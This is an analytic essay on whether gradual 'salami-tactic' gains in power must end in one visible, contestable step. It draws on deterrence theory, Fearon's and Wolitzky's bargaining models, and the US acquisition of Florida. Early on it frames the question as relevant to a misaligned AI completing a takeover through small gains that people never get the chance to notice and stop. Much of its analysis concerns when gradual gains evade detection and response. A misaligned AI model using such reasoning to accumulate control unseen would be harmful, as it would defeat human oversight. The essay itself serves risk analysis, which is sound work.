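# The last-slice problem: whether gradual gains in power must end in one visible, contestable step

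## The problem of the final step

The last-slice problem concerns how gradual strategies end. A state or party that wants something its rivals would fight to keep can take it in small pieces, choosing each piece so that no rival thinks it worth a fight. It is fairly clear why this works at the start, but much less clear how it works at the end. The ambitious side usually wants control of a territory or government, which seems to be something one either has or lacks. So either the campaign ends with an act big enough to provoke the response that the small gains avoided, or there is some way to gain control gradually without such an act.

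The problem was first studied in work on deterrence between states. It also matters for AI safety, because some people in that field fear a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend and would reject. People would probably get at least one chance to notice and stop such a system if it could complete its takeover only by seizing power openly, but they might get none if small gains were enough.

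### Why small gains work

Salami tactics are repeated limited gains at a rival's expense, each too small to provoke major retaliation. In *Salami Tactics*, Maass (2021) traces the phrase to the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to cut away ever larger parts of their own party. Thomas Schelling, the economist and nuclear strategist, applied the idea to the Cold War. In a passage Maass quotes, Schelling describes an intruder who begins with something too minor for anyone to react to and can then "increase it by imperceptible degrees, never quite presenting a sudden, dramatic challenge".

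Schelling is discussing commitments that depend on a trigger. A defender may have promised to respond to an invasion, for example, but if an intruder goes only slightly further each day, there is no natural point at which its actions become an invasion. Schelling adds that an intruder who meets resistance can pretend the trespass was accidental or unauthorised, and withdraw without seeming to back down.

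Campaigns like this mostly run in what American strategists call the gray zone, meaning hostile competition that stays below the level that would provoke a military or other forceful response. Hal Brands stresses in *Paradoxes of the Gray Zone* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016) that aggressors create ambiguity deliberately. They use proxy fighters, cyberattacks and propaganda to keep the victim unsure what is happening and who is behind it, while making gains that would normally take a war.

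A salami campaign usually proceeds by faits accomplis, changes that one side makes without the other's consent and that the other must then accept or take on the burden of reversing. Faits accomplis are common. Maass cites a finding by Dan Altman that since the First World War states have been roughly nine times more likely to gain territory this way than by coercive threat. In *Gray Is the New Black*, Bothwell (2021) separates slices too thin for the target to notice from quick grabs that the target sees but cannot justify a war over. For example, a defender may never notice that patrols have moved a little further each month, whereas it will notice soldiers on an island but won't think the island worth the risk.

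A successful grab also changes who has to start the fight. Before it, the intruder had to decide whether to risk a clash. Once the outpost is in place, the intruder can stay put, and the defender has to send someone to remove the outpost if it wants the situation to change. Maass quotes Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing on this point: "The former defender is now the potential challenger". The defender now carries the burden of escalation, meaning it must start a dangerous confrontation to get what it wants.

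Maass models this in two stages. One state decides whether to attempt a fait accompli, and its rival then decides whether to retaliate. The rival accepts the loss when it would lose more by retaliating than the influence, present and future, that it expects to save by trying to undo the change. Salami tactics therefore appeal most when the rival would lose a lot by retaliating, reversal is unlikely, the state loses little by making the grab, and the state expects to make further grabs but its rival has little fear of them. So aggressors try to sound legitimate and easily satisfied, which gives doves on the other side an argument for restraint.

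Suppose a province is worth 100 to its defender, who would lose 30 by fighting, and each fight would settle only the grab that provoked it. The defender would fight for the whole province. But if the aggressor takes it in ten slices worth 10 each, the defender would lose more by fighting for any slice than by giving it up. If the whole province can be divided this way, the defender has no more reason to fight for the tenth slice than for the first, and there is no last-slice problem.

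Now suppose that 60 of the 100 is a single piece that can't be divided, such as the obedience of the army. The aggressor can take the other 40 in small steps, but it has to take the 60 all at once, and a defender who will fight over any single step larger than 30 will fight over this one. The last slice is this final gain, which turns accumulated advantage into decisive control, meaning a position from which others can no longer remove the holder without greater losses than they would accept.

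The aggressor has two ways round. It can use its earlier gains to push the price of a fight above 60 before it reaches for the big piece, or it can find a way to cut what looked uncuttable. A good deal of the disagreement about final steps comes down to whether either of these is available in a given case. (A defender who looked ahead would count the future losses too, and might fight over the very first slice. Foresight may not save it, however: the political scientist James Fearon has modelled a rival who sees the whole sequence coming and still concedes everything.)

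### Milevski's argument that the gray zone has no exit

Milevski (2024), in *When Does Gray Zone Confrontation End?*, makes the best case that a final step is needed. He judges the gray zone as he thinks any strategic concept should be judged, by whether it helps anybody work out how to win. Michael Mazarr, the gray-zone theorist he takes most seriously, describes these campaigns by four features. They pursue political objectives in a coherent, integrated way, they rely mostly on non-military tools, they stay under the thresholds that would trigger escalation, and they move gradually instead of seeking a conclusive result within a set period. The last two features create a difficulty, because a side that stays under every threshold and never seeks a conclusive result has no obvious way to end the campaign. Mazarr grants that victory in the gray zone can be hard or even impossible to define.

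According to Milevski, the two sides instead enter a lopsided contest of endurance. The aggressor acts wherever the defender is absent. Guarding every inch to prevent this costs too much, so the defender falls back on legal protest, naval patrols through disputed water, or sanctions. It cares enough to stay involved but not enough to escalate. Milevski calls the result "a political holding pattern". Time seems to favour the aggressor, who may have a few more islands in five years, while the defender will have the same options it has today.

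Gradual pressure can fully win only things that can be taken in pieces, such as territory. Milevski argues that political will can be worn down only so far and that a choice of allegiance cannot be divided at all. Ukraine could lose land gradually, but it had to choose between west and east, and he holds that a country makes such a choice in a single moment. After taking Crimea in 2014, Russia could not get the choice it wanted through gradual pressure, and it invaded in 2022. The defender is no better off, since nothing it can do in the gray zone will make the aggressor give up aims it considers vital. Milevski thinks escalation may be the defender's only way out as well.

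This argument is strong for one kind of goal. Milevski makes an exception for aggressors who want only territory, and the exception is large because many aggressors have wanted only that. In terms of the numbers above, they want a province that can be divided into ever smaller pieces.

The claim about the single moment is also weaker than it looks. A vote to join an alliance happens on a particular day, but the people entitled to vote, the parties they can choose between and the news they read can all change gradually beforehand, so that the result is more or less settled before the vote. Although Milevski shows that the choice is discrete, he does not show that everything that determines it must be discrete too. Vladimir Putin had, on Milevski's own account, run out of patience when he began the war. That one war shows that gradual pressure had failed by 2022, or that Putin believed it had,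 but not that it was bound to fail.

### Wylie on sequential and cumulative strategies

The same conclusion is often supported with an older distinction between sequential and cumulative strategies. Jones (2025) finds it in an April 1952 article about the war in the Pacific by J. C. Wylie, an American naval officer. A sequential strategy is a series of discrete steps, each of which depends on the one before. Douglas MacArthur and Chester Nimitz advanced across the Pacific this way, one island group after another. A cumulative strategy is a collection of lesser actions that do not depend on one another. Wylie's example is the submarine campaign against Japanese merchant shipping, which eventually sank 55 percent of the tonnage. No single sinking mattered much, and the sinkings could have happened in a different order with the same result.

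Salami tactics do not fit neatly into either the sequential or the cumulative category. One outpost often makes the next possible, as in a sequential campaign, but the side building them relies on its rival to treat each one as isolated and trivial, as if the campaign were cumulative.

Holmes (2015), in *Cumulative Warfare*, reports that Wylie doubted a cumulative strategy could win by itself. On this reading, scattered actions weaken an enemy without shocking it into doing anything, and a side relies on them when it is too weak for sequential operations or wants to make small attacks away from the main front. Ideally, a side combines the two, so that slow attrition reduces the enemy's ability to resist direct blows. In *The Insurgents' Playbook* (2013), published in The Diplomat, Holmes draws the practical lesson that rebels begin with cumulative operations and switch to sequential ones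 when they are strong enough. If that is right, the last slice is generally a decisive campaign, which small gains prepare but cannot replace.

Wylie's own text supports this view less than one might expect. In a lecture to the Naval War College in September 1952, published as Wylie (1952), *Maritime Strategy*, he starts from the premise that the aim of any war is some measure of control over the enemy, and asks how sea powers have gained it. He says that command of the sea is never enough and that the victor must then project some other force onto the land, but the forces he has in mind include economic pressure as well as armies. He names economic suffocation as the main instrument that brought Japan to acquiesce. He describes the exploitation of sea power as a great deal of slow stifling with a few critical thrusts. He complains that the thrusts get all the attention, although they would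 not be critical without "the tedious and constant tightening of the screws".

Two of Wylie's historical examples bear on the final step. In the Anglo-Dutch wars, England won control at sea and could have strangled Dutch trade, as it had already done to Spain. The Dutch saw this coming and reached an agreement first, so the conflict ended at a definite moment without England having to make the last move. In the war against Napoleon, Wylie says, Britain spent the ten years after Trafalgar keeping up the economic war, paying for other countries' armies, and landing troops wherever the French were exposed, then withdrawing them when the French came back in force. It never tied itself to a single plan for winning. In Wylie's judgement, Napoleon seems never to have understood that sea power lay behind the resistance that kept reviving against him, even though he spent years openly fighting opponents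 he could see.

Wylie's work therefore offers only doubtful support for the claim that accumulation cannot decide, but it doesn't clearly refute the claim either. The submarines and the island campaigns ran at the same time, so we cannot infer from Japan's defeat what the submarines would have achieved alone. Likewise, Napoleon lost an army in Russia as well as his trade. Perhaps Wylie's most relevant idea concerns timing. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, an anonymous set of study notes on his theory, he held that small actions pile up until "at some unknown point" their mass may be large enough to be critical. Study notes are weak evidence of his exact views, but the idea is useful whoever had it. It suggests that there is a point of no return, after which the losing side can no longer recover control, whether or not it knows this, and that this point need not coincide with any event.

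### The case for accumulation alone

Theorists of cyber conflict go further than Wylie did. Under persistent engagement, the doctrine of US Cyber Command, American operators continuously contest their rivals' operations instead of waiting to punish an attack. Richard Harknett developed the theory behind it with Max Smeets and, in a book, with Michael Fischerkeller and Emily Goldman. They argue that linked operations below the level of armed conflict can add up to strategic results without a final battle.

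Fischerkeller and Harknett (2021), in *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for U.S. Cyber Strategy*, base their case on the previous fifteen years, when Washington put deterrence first in its cyber strategy. Operations destructive enough to count as armed attacks remained rare, which they are willing to credit to deterrence. Below that level, hostile campaigns became more frequent and more sophisticated, and they believe these campaigns reduced the political and economic power of the United States relative to its rivals. American officials had kept their thresholds vague, partly to discourage adversaries from operating just below them, but adversaries did so anyway. Several senators complained in public that the country was being hit and doing nothing, so the campaigns had clearly been noticed, which makes this case much closer to Bothwell's island than to her creeping patrols.

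A final step should be unnecessary when one side can gain without the other having to decide anything. Fischerkeller and Harknett distinguish coercion, in which one side tries to make the other decide something, from exploitation, in which it gains by using the other's vulnerabilities. Someone who copies an aircraft design from a contractor's network does not need the contractor to agree, or even to know. Milevski's argument depends on a moment when the victim must choose, so it has little force when the gain doesn't require that choice.

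This evidence does not show that gradual gains lead to decisive control. Fischerkeller and Harknett describe a loss of relative advantage, and they wrote to persuade the government that a better strategy could halt the loss and eventually reverse it. If the losing side can still recover by changing its policy, it can still remove the winner. Fischerkeller and Harknett may well be right that accumulation makes one side much weaker and the other much stronger without a fight, but a record of rising hostile activity cannot establish whether accumulation can also leave the weaker side unable to recover.

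If the aggressor needs somebody's consent or obedience and cannot get it in parts, Milevski's reasoning applies, and one should expect an open act by either side. But an open act may never come if the aggressor can take what it needs without asking, or can gradually change whose consent it needs.

### Three questions

Only cases can show which of these happens, and under what conditions. Three questions help to tell them apart.

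1. *Was there a discrete step?* A discrete step is an act at an identifiable time by which control changes hands. A coup is one, and so is a surrender, which means that the person who takes the step may be the one who loses by it.
2. *Did those able to contest it see it in time?* A step is contestable if others can see it in time and still have the means to block or reverse it. Publicity does not make it so. A step can take place in full view after the point of no return, or in full view of people who have no means of stopping it.
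3. *Did their response reverse it?* A response can hurt the aggressor badly and still leave it in possession. Maass notes that once a fait accompli has changed the facts beyond any realistic restoration, retaliation can serve only to punish, and punishment without recovery counts here as a no.

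## A bargaining model in which a rival concedes everything

Foresight may not protect a state against salami tactics. The two-stage model in *Salami Tactics* covers one grab and one reply, but Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, lets the grabs go on for as long as both states survive. He assumes that each state knows everything relevant about the other, including where the sequence leads. In the simplest version of his model, the defender still never fights, and it loses everything.

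### How the model sets the size of a slice

Two states divide a territory of size 1. State 1 holds a share *x* and state 2 holds the rest. In each period state 1 chooses a new division, which Fearon suggests picturing as a military grab, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. A war ends the game, and the winner keeps the whole territory for good.

State 1's chance of winning a war is *p(x)*, where *x* is the share of the land it held in the previous period. State 2 therefore gets better odds by fighting as soon as state 1 seizes land, rather than accepting the loss and fighting later, because state 1 has not yet had time to use the new land militarily and the old odds still apply.

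The model also uses *c₂*, the cost of a war to state 2, in units where holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1. The discount factor *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit received next period. A patient state has a *δ* close to 1. Holding the whole territory for ever is worth 1 + *δ* + *δ*² + … = 1/(1 − *δ*).

Suppose state 1 held *y* last period and now takes *x*. If state 2 fights, it can expect

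(1 − *p(y)*)/(1 − *δ*) − *c₂*.

If it accepts, it enjoys 1 − *x* for one period and then faces the same kind of choice at the new odds. State 1 wants as much as it can get without a war, so in every period it takes exactly enough to leave state 2 indifferent between accepting and fighting. State 2 can therefore expect its position next period to be worth whatever a fight would be worth then. The largest slice it will accept today solves

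(1 − *p(y)*)/(1 − *δ*) − *c₂* = (1 − *x*) + *δ*[(1 − *p(x)*)/(1 − *δ*) − *c₂*].

Fearon proves that the game has only one equilibrium in which neither state relies on threats it would not carry out, and that this equilibrium involves no war. The proof needs three conditions: neither state likes gambling for its own sake, the territory can be divided as finely as one likes, and *p* is continuous, so that a tiny change in territory never changes the odds sharply. Then state 1 can always find a division that state 2 will just accept. State 1 prefers this division to war because war wastes resources, and since state 2 gets no more from peace than it would from fighting, state 1 keeps everything saved by avoiding the war.

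The equation becomes simple when *p(x)* = *x*, meaning that a state with 60 percent of the territory wins 60 percent of the time. The terms in *x* on the right then add up to (1 − *x*)/(1 − *δ*), and what remains is

*x* − *y* = *c₂*(1 − *δ*)².

State 1 takes a slice of this size in every period. If state 2 accepts, its only gain is to put off the cost of war by one period, which is worth *c₂*(1 − *δ*). Its prospects are then worse by *x* − *y* in every period from now on, a loss of (*x* − *y*)/(1 − *δ*). The slice is the largest for which this loss does not exceed the value of the delay.

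### A worked example

Let *δ* be 0.9 and *c₂* be 2, and let each state start with half the territory. Holding all the territory forever is then worth 10, so a war would do state 2 damage equal to a fifth of that total. Each slice is 2 × 0.1², or 0.02.

At the start, fighting is worth 0.5 × 10 − 2 = 3 to state 2. If it accepts the first slice, it gets 0.48 now, and next period its position is worth 0.48 × 10 − 2 = 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today. These add up to 3, the same as fighting, so it accepts. The same reasoning applies to the next slice, except that state 2 is now a little weaker. Fighting is worth 2 to state 2 after five slices and 1 after ten.

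After fifteen slices state 1 holds 0.8, and a fight is worth (1 − 0.8)/0.1 − 2 = 0 to state 2. Surrender is also worth 0, so state 2 will accept the loss of its remaining 0.2 all at once. This ending is an inference from Fearon's rules, not a result he states. The formula in his draft continues with slices of 0.02 until state 1 holds 0.98, because it treats a state that has lost everything as if it still faced the losses of a hopeless war in the next period. But the draft also says that elimination ends the game, so an eliminated state would face no such losses. Fearon does describe the same kind of ending in words, saying that at some point state 2 prefers to "go out of business" quietly, much as Spain would sign away what it still held of Florida.

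The last grab in this example is ten times the size of any before it. It happens at a definite time, in full view, and state 2 could still resist with a one-in-five chance of winning, but it doesn't. State 1 already has decisive control by the fifteenth slice, because by then the losses from removing it would outweigh the gains for anyone who tried. That slice looks exactly like the fourteen before it. The decisive act therefore comes before the open one, and someone who waited for the open act would be too late to stop state 1 from gaining decisive control.

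State 2's foresight does make some difference. Fearon compares this game with one in which the territory has no effect on military strength. In the comparison game, with the same numbers, state 1 would take *c₂*(1 − *δ*), or 0.2, in the first period and then stop for good at 0.7. When territory brings power, state 2 resists harder, and it takes state 1 ten periods to gain what it would otherwise have gained in one. But then the slicing doesn't stop. More patience buys more time: with *δ* at 0.99 and the same *c₂*, each slice shrinks to 0.0002. (Part of this is because the war has become cheap. It still costs 2, but the territory is now worth 100.)

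But I would not put much weight on the total defeat in this example, and neither does Fearon. When *p(x)* = *x*, neither state would ever start a war just to improve its share, so the outcome depends on who has the right to make the offers. Fearon points out that if both states made their demands simultaneously, almost any outcome would be possible, including peace at the original division. The example proves that a rival with perfect foresight can lose everything without a fight, but it gives little indication of how often this happens.

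Real states also sometimes fight rather than let themselves be eliminated. Fearon mentions Finland and Poland in 1939 and Chechnya in 1994, all of which fought much stronger opponents they could expect to lose to. He suggests three possible explanations, none of which is in the model. Such states may be protecting a reputation or hoping for outside help, or their leaders may face different incentives from their citizens.

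### When the slicing stops

The most important factor is how strongly territory affects the odds of winning. Fearon calls a situation defense dominant when a moderate change in territory near an even split changes the odds only a little, and offense dominant when it changes them a lot. In his linear examples, a coefficient *b* measures this sensitivity, so that *p(x)* = ½(1 − *b*) + *bx*, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. The dividing line is *b* = 1, where *p(x)* = *x*.

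If *b* is below 1, slicing tends towards a stable division at

*x\** = ½ + *c₂*(1 − *δ*)/(1 − *b*).

If *b* is 0.5 and the costs and patience stay as in the example, state 1's first slice is about 0.036 and each later slice is about nine percent smaller than the one before, so its share approaches 0.9 and never passes it. At that point state 2 would still win three wars in ten. A fight is worth 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1 to state 2, the same as keeping a tenth of the territory forever, so it would fight rather than concede more. State 2 grows more resolved as it loses territory because its military position worsens more slowly than its holdings, even though its remaining land is a smaller prize.

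A tenth is a small share, and State 2 does this badly because war would do it so much damage. If *c₂* were 0.5 instead of 2, the slicing would settle at 0.6. So a defender in this position can protect itself by reducing the damage it would suffer in a war, even if it does nothing to improve its odds of winning.

If *b* is above 1, the same formula gives a tipping point. With *b* at 2 and the original costs, it is 0.3. A state 1 that starts above 0.3 takes more and more territory, and by the arithmetic used above, state 2 will surrender everything once state 1 holds 0.65. State 2 therefore gives up earlier than in the basic example, while it still has about a third of the territory. A state 1 that starts below 0.3 has to keep giving land away to avoid a war until it has almost nothing left, even though it makes all the offers.

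These two patterns are much more robust than the result for *p(x)* = *x*. Fearon shows that they hold under any procedure that lets either state fight in each period instead of accepting a deal, provided the division moves in only one direction and each state would rather fight than accept some divisions permanently. Under these conditions, a reasonably balanced start leads to a stable balance if defense is dominant, and a sufficiently unequal start leads to the elimination or near-elimination of the weaker side if offense is dominant.

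Whether the ambitious side can gain everything gradually depends partly on how much easier each gain makes the next. If the effect is too weak, the gains stop, and that side has to settle for what it has or try something else.

### What brings back the fight

The no-war result fails if *p* jumps. Fearon's examples of where this can happen are rivers, mountains and lines of fortification. State 2 may be able to lose land steadily on the far side of a river without much harm, but the odds of winning a war change abruptly once state 1 has a foothold on the near bank.

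Suppose state 1 holds 0.6 and has reached such a river, and even a tiny foothold across it would add five percentage points to its chance of winning. These numbers illustrate Fearon's conditions but are not his. The costs and patience are as before.

- If state 1 would win with probability 0.6, a fight is worth 2 to state 2, whereas giving up the foothold would leave it with 1.75. It will therefore fight for the bank. But state 1 gets 6 by staying where it is, and less than 6 from a war once it has paid its own costs. It stops at the river, and there is neither a war nor a last slice.
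- If state 1 would win with probability 0.75 while holding only 0.6 of the land, and a war would cost it 1, it gets 6.5 from a war and 6 from stopping. State 2 gets 0.5 from a fight and 0.4 from giving way. State 1 crosses, and state 2 resists.

The second case is the classic form of the last-slice problem. It requires both the jump and an ambitious side with more military power than its present share reflects, which Fearon calls being dissatisfied with the division. If the ambitious side is not dissatisfied, it stops.

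Both states know the war is wasteful. They would do better if state 1 took a little land across the river and promised not to exploit the advantage, but state 2 knows that state 1 would exploit it. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why a rising state does not remove this worry by limiting its own future strength, as states sometimes do when they create demilitarised zones. This could smooth out a jump in power, but only if the other side could trust the limits to last.

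Indivisible stakes have a similar effect. If the territory comes in pieces that can't be split, each concession changes the odds by a fixed amount. Fearon finds that, however small the smallest piece is, a state that cares enough about the future will refuse to give it up. War then follows if the other state is dissatisfied, and the status quo stays frozen if it isn't. This gives some formal support to Milevski's argument about choices of allegiance, although an indivisible prize may end a campaign without any escalation.

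Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that the obstacle to a peaceful settlement is the inability to commit to it, rather than indivisibility. Even if two states want something that only one can have, they could draw lots for it, with each side's chances equal to its chances in a war. Both would prefer this to fighting, since they would face the same odds and avoid the destruction of war. They don't do it because the loser would have no reason to respect the draw. On this view, the size of the last slice matters less than the fact that nobody can make a believable promise about what happens after it.

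Powell finds the same problem behind several kinds of war. A state that is about to become stronger can satisfy its rival now only by promising it a generous share later, when the state will be strong enough to break the promise. War follows when one side's gain in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the total after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. The danger therefore comes from large, rapid shifts, which implies that an aggressor should gain power slowly.

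Powell also corrects Fearon on how big a jump must be to cause a war. In Fearon's model any jump can be enough if the states are patient enough, but this is partly because a one-off loss matters little beside a very long future. Powell instead assumes that war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake. If the dissatisfied state only receives offers, the jump must then be at least *d*/(1 − *d*), or 25 percentage points when war destroys a fifth. If the dissatisfied state also makes the offers, a jump of any size can still be enough. The second case resembles salami tactics, where the side that wants more also does the grabbing.

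Going slowly may not be safe in every setting. Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, possibly after a delay. This is compatible with Fearon's peaceful slicing because the shifts have different causes. In the standard models of preventive war, power shifts for reasons such as faster economic growth, which the declining state cannot stop by refusing a concession. In Fearon's model, the concessions themselves shift power, and state 1 can keep each one small enough to be acceptable. An aggressor who is also growing for other reasons has less control over the pace.

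Powell adds a reason to fight that Fearon leaves out: guarding the status quo costs money. A state may prefer one war to paying for deterrence indefinitely. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of permanently deterring the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. A defender in a long contest of endurance may weigh a fight against many more years of patrols, with little regard for how small the next slice is.

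### When the defender cannot see clearly

Fearon's states know each other's strength, costs and intentions. Relaxing this assumption could help either side.

A defender who doesn't know how much its rival wants may concede in the hope that the rival will soon be satisfied, which can help the aggressor for a time. Powell describes British policy towards Hitler in this way. After Germany annexed Austria in 1938, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, accepted that this might be the first step in an eastward expansion but warned against rushing to that conclusion. Britain became much more confident about Hitler's aims after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939. It fought over Poland that September, though Hitler had told his commanders in late August that the West would probably not intervene. Britain's growing certainty helped to bring about its response,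 and Powell takes this as evidence against models in which a fully informed defender always prefers to appease.

The political scientists Debs and Monteiro argue, according to Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, that if rivals can fully observe a military build-up that takes time to take effect, the threat of a preventive attack will deter it. A state that wants to change the balance of power radically will therefore try to keep its efforts secret or ambiguous. This suggests that an aggressor will try to hide any preparation the last slice needs.

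In *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, Wolitzky (2022) models one player who claims a share of a resource and another who gets only an imperfect signal of the claim's size before deciding whether to accept it or start a conflict. His examples include a half-built installation that might be civilian or military. The claimant can take so much that the other player would be better off fighting, which a fully informed opponent would never allow.

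Conflict now happens even though each player knows exactly what the other wants. If the responder always accepted, the claimant would take too much. The responder therefore has to reject when its signal looks bad enough, and it will sometimes do so by mistake. In a single round, the claimant takes everything the responder could have saved by avoiding a conflict. When the signal's typical error is as large as the whole prize, the players avoid conflict only 38 percent of the time. The risk of conflict shrinks towards zero as the error does.

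When the players meet repeatedly, the outcome depends on who sees the signal. If both see it, and very high readings are strong enough evidence of an excessive claim, the responder can set a tripwire and fight whenever the signal crosses it. If the responder ever lets a crossing pass, both players conclude that deterrence has failed and fall into permanent conflict. The prospect of that conflict gives the responder a reason to fight over a claim that isn't worth a fight in itself, which is the reason salami tactics are supposed to remove. With patient players, such a tripwire can hold the claimant to almost any share.

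If only the responder sees the signal, this no longer works. A responder that would gain by accepting will accept regardless of what it has seen, because the claimant doesn't know that it saw a crossing and so cannot treat its silence as a sign of weakness. Since the response does not depend on how much the claimant takes, the claimant takes more, until the responder gains nothing by keeping the peace. Wolitzky proves the result for players whose behaviour depends on the shared record of which past claims were accepted or rejected and on the responder's latest signal. He leaves open whether more complicated strategies could do better, though he suspects that they would be unrealistic.

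A defender can therefore see a step in time to contest it, and have the means to do so, but still be unable to deter it. To be deterred, the aggressor must also know that the defender has seen the step. I think this is the model's most useful addition to Fearon's, although the two don't combine neatly, since a successful claim in Wolitzky's game doesn't make the claimant any stronger.

Wolitzky also considers a version closer to salami tactics, in which rejecting a claim starts a conflict that never ends. The chance that peace survives falls to zero over time, whether the signals are public or private. If the risk of conflict ever became negligible, the claimant could take the maximum in every later period with almost no risk, and the responder would not accept that. The risk therefore persists, and conflict eventually breaks out. In Fearon's model, which assumes perfect observation, conflict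 need never occur. We can't tell from either model how long a real campaign could go on before conflict, but Wolitzky's makes it doubtful that an aggressor can rely on small claims indefinitely when its rival has to guess their size.

He advises defenders to publicise what they detect. Firms and governments that discover a cyberattack often prefer to keep quiet, because announcing it would force them to decide what to do about it. But their silence deprives them of the shared signal that a tripwire depends on.

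## The United States in Florida, 1810 to 1821

Spain lost Florida to the United States in pieces over about a decade, and never fought a war to keep it. Spain knew what the United States wanted, because Presidents Jefferson, Madison and Monroe were open about wanting to annex all of Florida. Richard Maass uses the case in *Salami Tactics* to illustrate his model. The case is also useful for the last-slice problem, because the United States made its final gain through a treaty that a Spanish minister signed in Washington.

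Florida was then two colonies. East Florida was the peninsula, and West Florida ran along the Gulf coast to the Mississippi and included Mobile and Baton Rouge. Whoever held that coast controlled the river mouths through which American farmers shipped their crops. Jefferson tried to buy the area in 1802 and got Louisiana instead. He then claimed that West Florida had been part of the purchase, but France would not support this claim.

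### Revolts, agents and a claim of title

In June 1810 William Claiborne, the governor of the neighbouring Orleans Territory, met Madison and then sent secret instructions to William Wykoff, a leading citizen of the Baton Rouge area. Belko (2011) recounts in *The Origins of the Monroe Doctrine Revisited* that Claiborne thought the United States already owned West Florida, but wrote that "it would be more pleasing" if the inhabitants first asked it to take possession. He wanted Wykoff to encourage a convention that would make this request. Of the fourteen delegates who met in July, thirteen were born in the United States, and Claiborne had recommended four. The convention's militia took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge on 23 September. The delegates declared independence three days later and asked for American protection on 10 October. Madison ordered the occupation on 27 October.

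The rebels had done the fighting before any American official arrived. In *Proclamation 16*, Madison said that he was taking possession of land the United States had already bought, that a crisis had forced him to act, and that the land would remain open to "fair and friendly negotiation". He claimed everything as far as the Perdido River, including Mobile, but Claiborne had orders not to use force against any post that Spanish troops still held. Spain kept Mobile for the time being, but could have recovered Baton Rouge only by attacking Americans who had not attacked it.

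Madison told Jefferson that Spain, Britain and France would all resent the occupation, and that it could bring on "not a triangular, but quadrangular contest". Britain was far more dangerous than Spain, so he needed each gain to be too small for either country to fight over.

The same method worked badly in East Florida. In March 1812 George Mathews, a former governor of Georgia acting as an American agent, led seventy Georgians and nine Floridians who called themselves "Patriots". They seized the border town of Fernandina and Amelia Island. Britain protested, and Madison disavowed Mathews. But Madison also told Georgia's governor not to make the Patriots hand the land back to Spain, and later suggested that its return could be delayed if Spain refused them amnesty.

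Maass treats the disavowal as a pretence, but Stagg (2006), in *George Mathews and John McKee*, argues that Mathews and his fellow agent went well beyond Madison's policy. Their instructions let them accept territory if the local authorities offered it, or occupy it if another European power tried to take it, but did not let them start a revolution. Mathews also hoped to buy land in Florida from a British trading firm. The publisher's summary of Cusick's *The Other War of 1812* (2007) describes Madison's backing for the invasion as "halfhearted".

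These accounts are easy to reconcile. An agent can exceed his orders, and a president can disown him and still try to keep what he took. A denial is also more convincing when it is partly true, so Spain could not easily tell how much of what it faced was American policy and how much was the work of adventurers whom Washington was slow to restrain.

The United States made its next gain without help from rebels. During the War of 1812 against Britain, the Senate narrowly defeated a plan to seize Florida, but Congress authorised the capture of Mobile. The town surrendered without a fight in April 1813. The United States seized it openly, but it was a single town that Madison had publicly claimed since 1810.

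In 1817 the Americans took Amelia Island, but not directly from Spain. Gregor MacGregor, a Scottish adventurer, had captured it that summer and proclaimed a "Republic of the Floridas". After his men left, the French privateer Louis-Michel Aury occupied it in the name of independent Mexico. Monroe sent troops to remove Aury's men in December. John Quincy Adams, his secretary of state, had argued in cabinet that removing them would show the United States could keep order where Spain could not.

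### Jackson's invasion

In March 1818 General Andrew Jackson entered Florida with more than a thousand men, under orders to deal with the Seminoles. He seized every remaining Spanish fort except St. Augustine. He ordered its capture too, but Monroe countermanded the order. The garrisons at St. Marks and Pensacola surrendered without fighting. According to *Acquisition of Florida*, an American government history page, Jackson also executed two British citizens on charges of inciting Seminoles and escaped slaves.

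This was a large, open attack by an American army, which salami tactics are supposed to avoid. It still brought no war, partly because the American government disowned it afterwards. Monroe said that Jackson had exceeded his orders, and rebuked him strongly enough to convince Luis de Onís, the Spanish minister in Washington, that the general had acted alone. Spain could then treat the invasion as one man's misconduct. Adams meanwhile defended Jackson and cited the captured forts in demanding that Spain either control the inhabitants of East Florida or cede it.

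Spain also had no ally to fight beside it. It had hoped for help from the Concert of Europe, the great powers' arrangement for keeping the peace after Napoleon. Britain had a navy strong enough to help and, after the executions, a possible grievance against the United States. But it wanted trade concessions from Spain and had little interest in restoring the Spanish Empire. In October 1818 the powers met at Aix-la-Chapelle without inviting King Ferdinand. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, persuaded them to refuse Spain military aid "even if the most suitable propositions were made by Spain".

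Spain had already considered leaving Florida before Jackson crossed the border in March 1818. The treaty text in Fordham's *United States-Spain* cancels all royal land grants made after 24 January 1818, because Spain first proposed to cede the Floridas on that date. According to Papers of Abraham Lincoln's *Adams-Onís Treaty*, negotiations over the boundaries had largely stalled until the invasion forced the issue. Both may be right if Spain was willing to give up Florida in January but had not agreed on terms. Adams then pressed Onís by warning him that without an early settlement Spain "would not have the possession of Florida to give us".

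### What Spain signed, and what it got

Adams and Onís signed the treaty on 22 February 1819, and the United States ratified it three days later. Ratifications were due to be exchanged within six months of the signing, but Ferdinand did not ratify until 24 October 1820, so the Senate had to consent again. The official record, *Treaty of Amity, Settlement, and Limits*, dates the exchange and the proclamation to 22 February 1821. Spanish officers then had six months to hand over their posts, and the United States agreed to supply ships to take them to Havana.

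Spain ceded "all the territories which belong to him", meaning the king, east of the Mississippi. This wording covered both Floridas and allowed the two sides to avoid saying who had owned Baton Rouge since 1810. Spain also gave up its claims to the Pacific Northwest. It received several things in return:

- The United States accepted a boundary from the mouth of the Sabine River to the Pacific, and renounced "forever" its claims to the land south and west of it, including Texas.
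- Spain received no money, but the United States took over its own citizens' claims against Spain, up to a limit of $5 million.
- Spanish ships carrying Spanish goods could use Pensacola and St. Augustine for twelve years on the same terms as American ships.
- The United States promised to compensate Spanish officers and inhabitants for any injuries by Jackson's army that they could establish in law.

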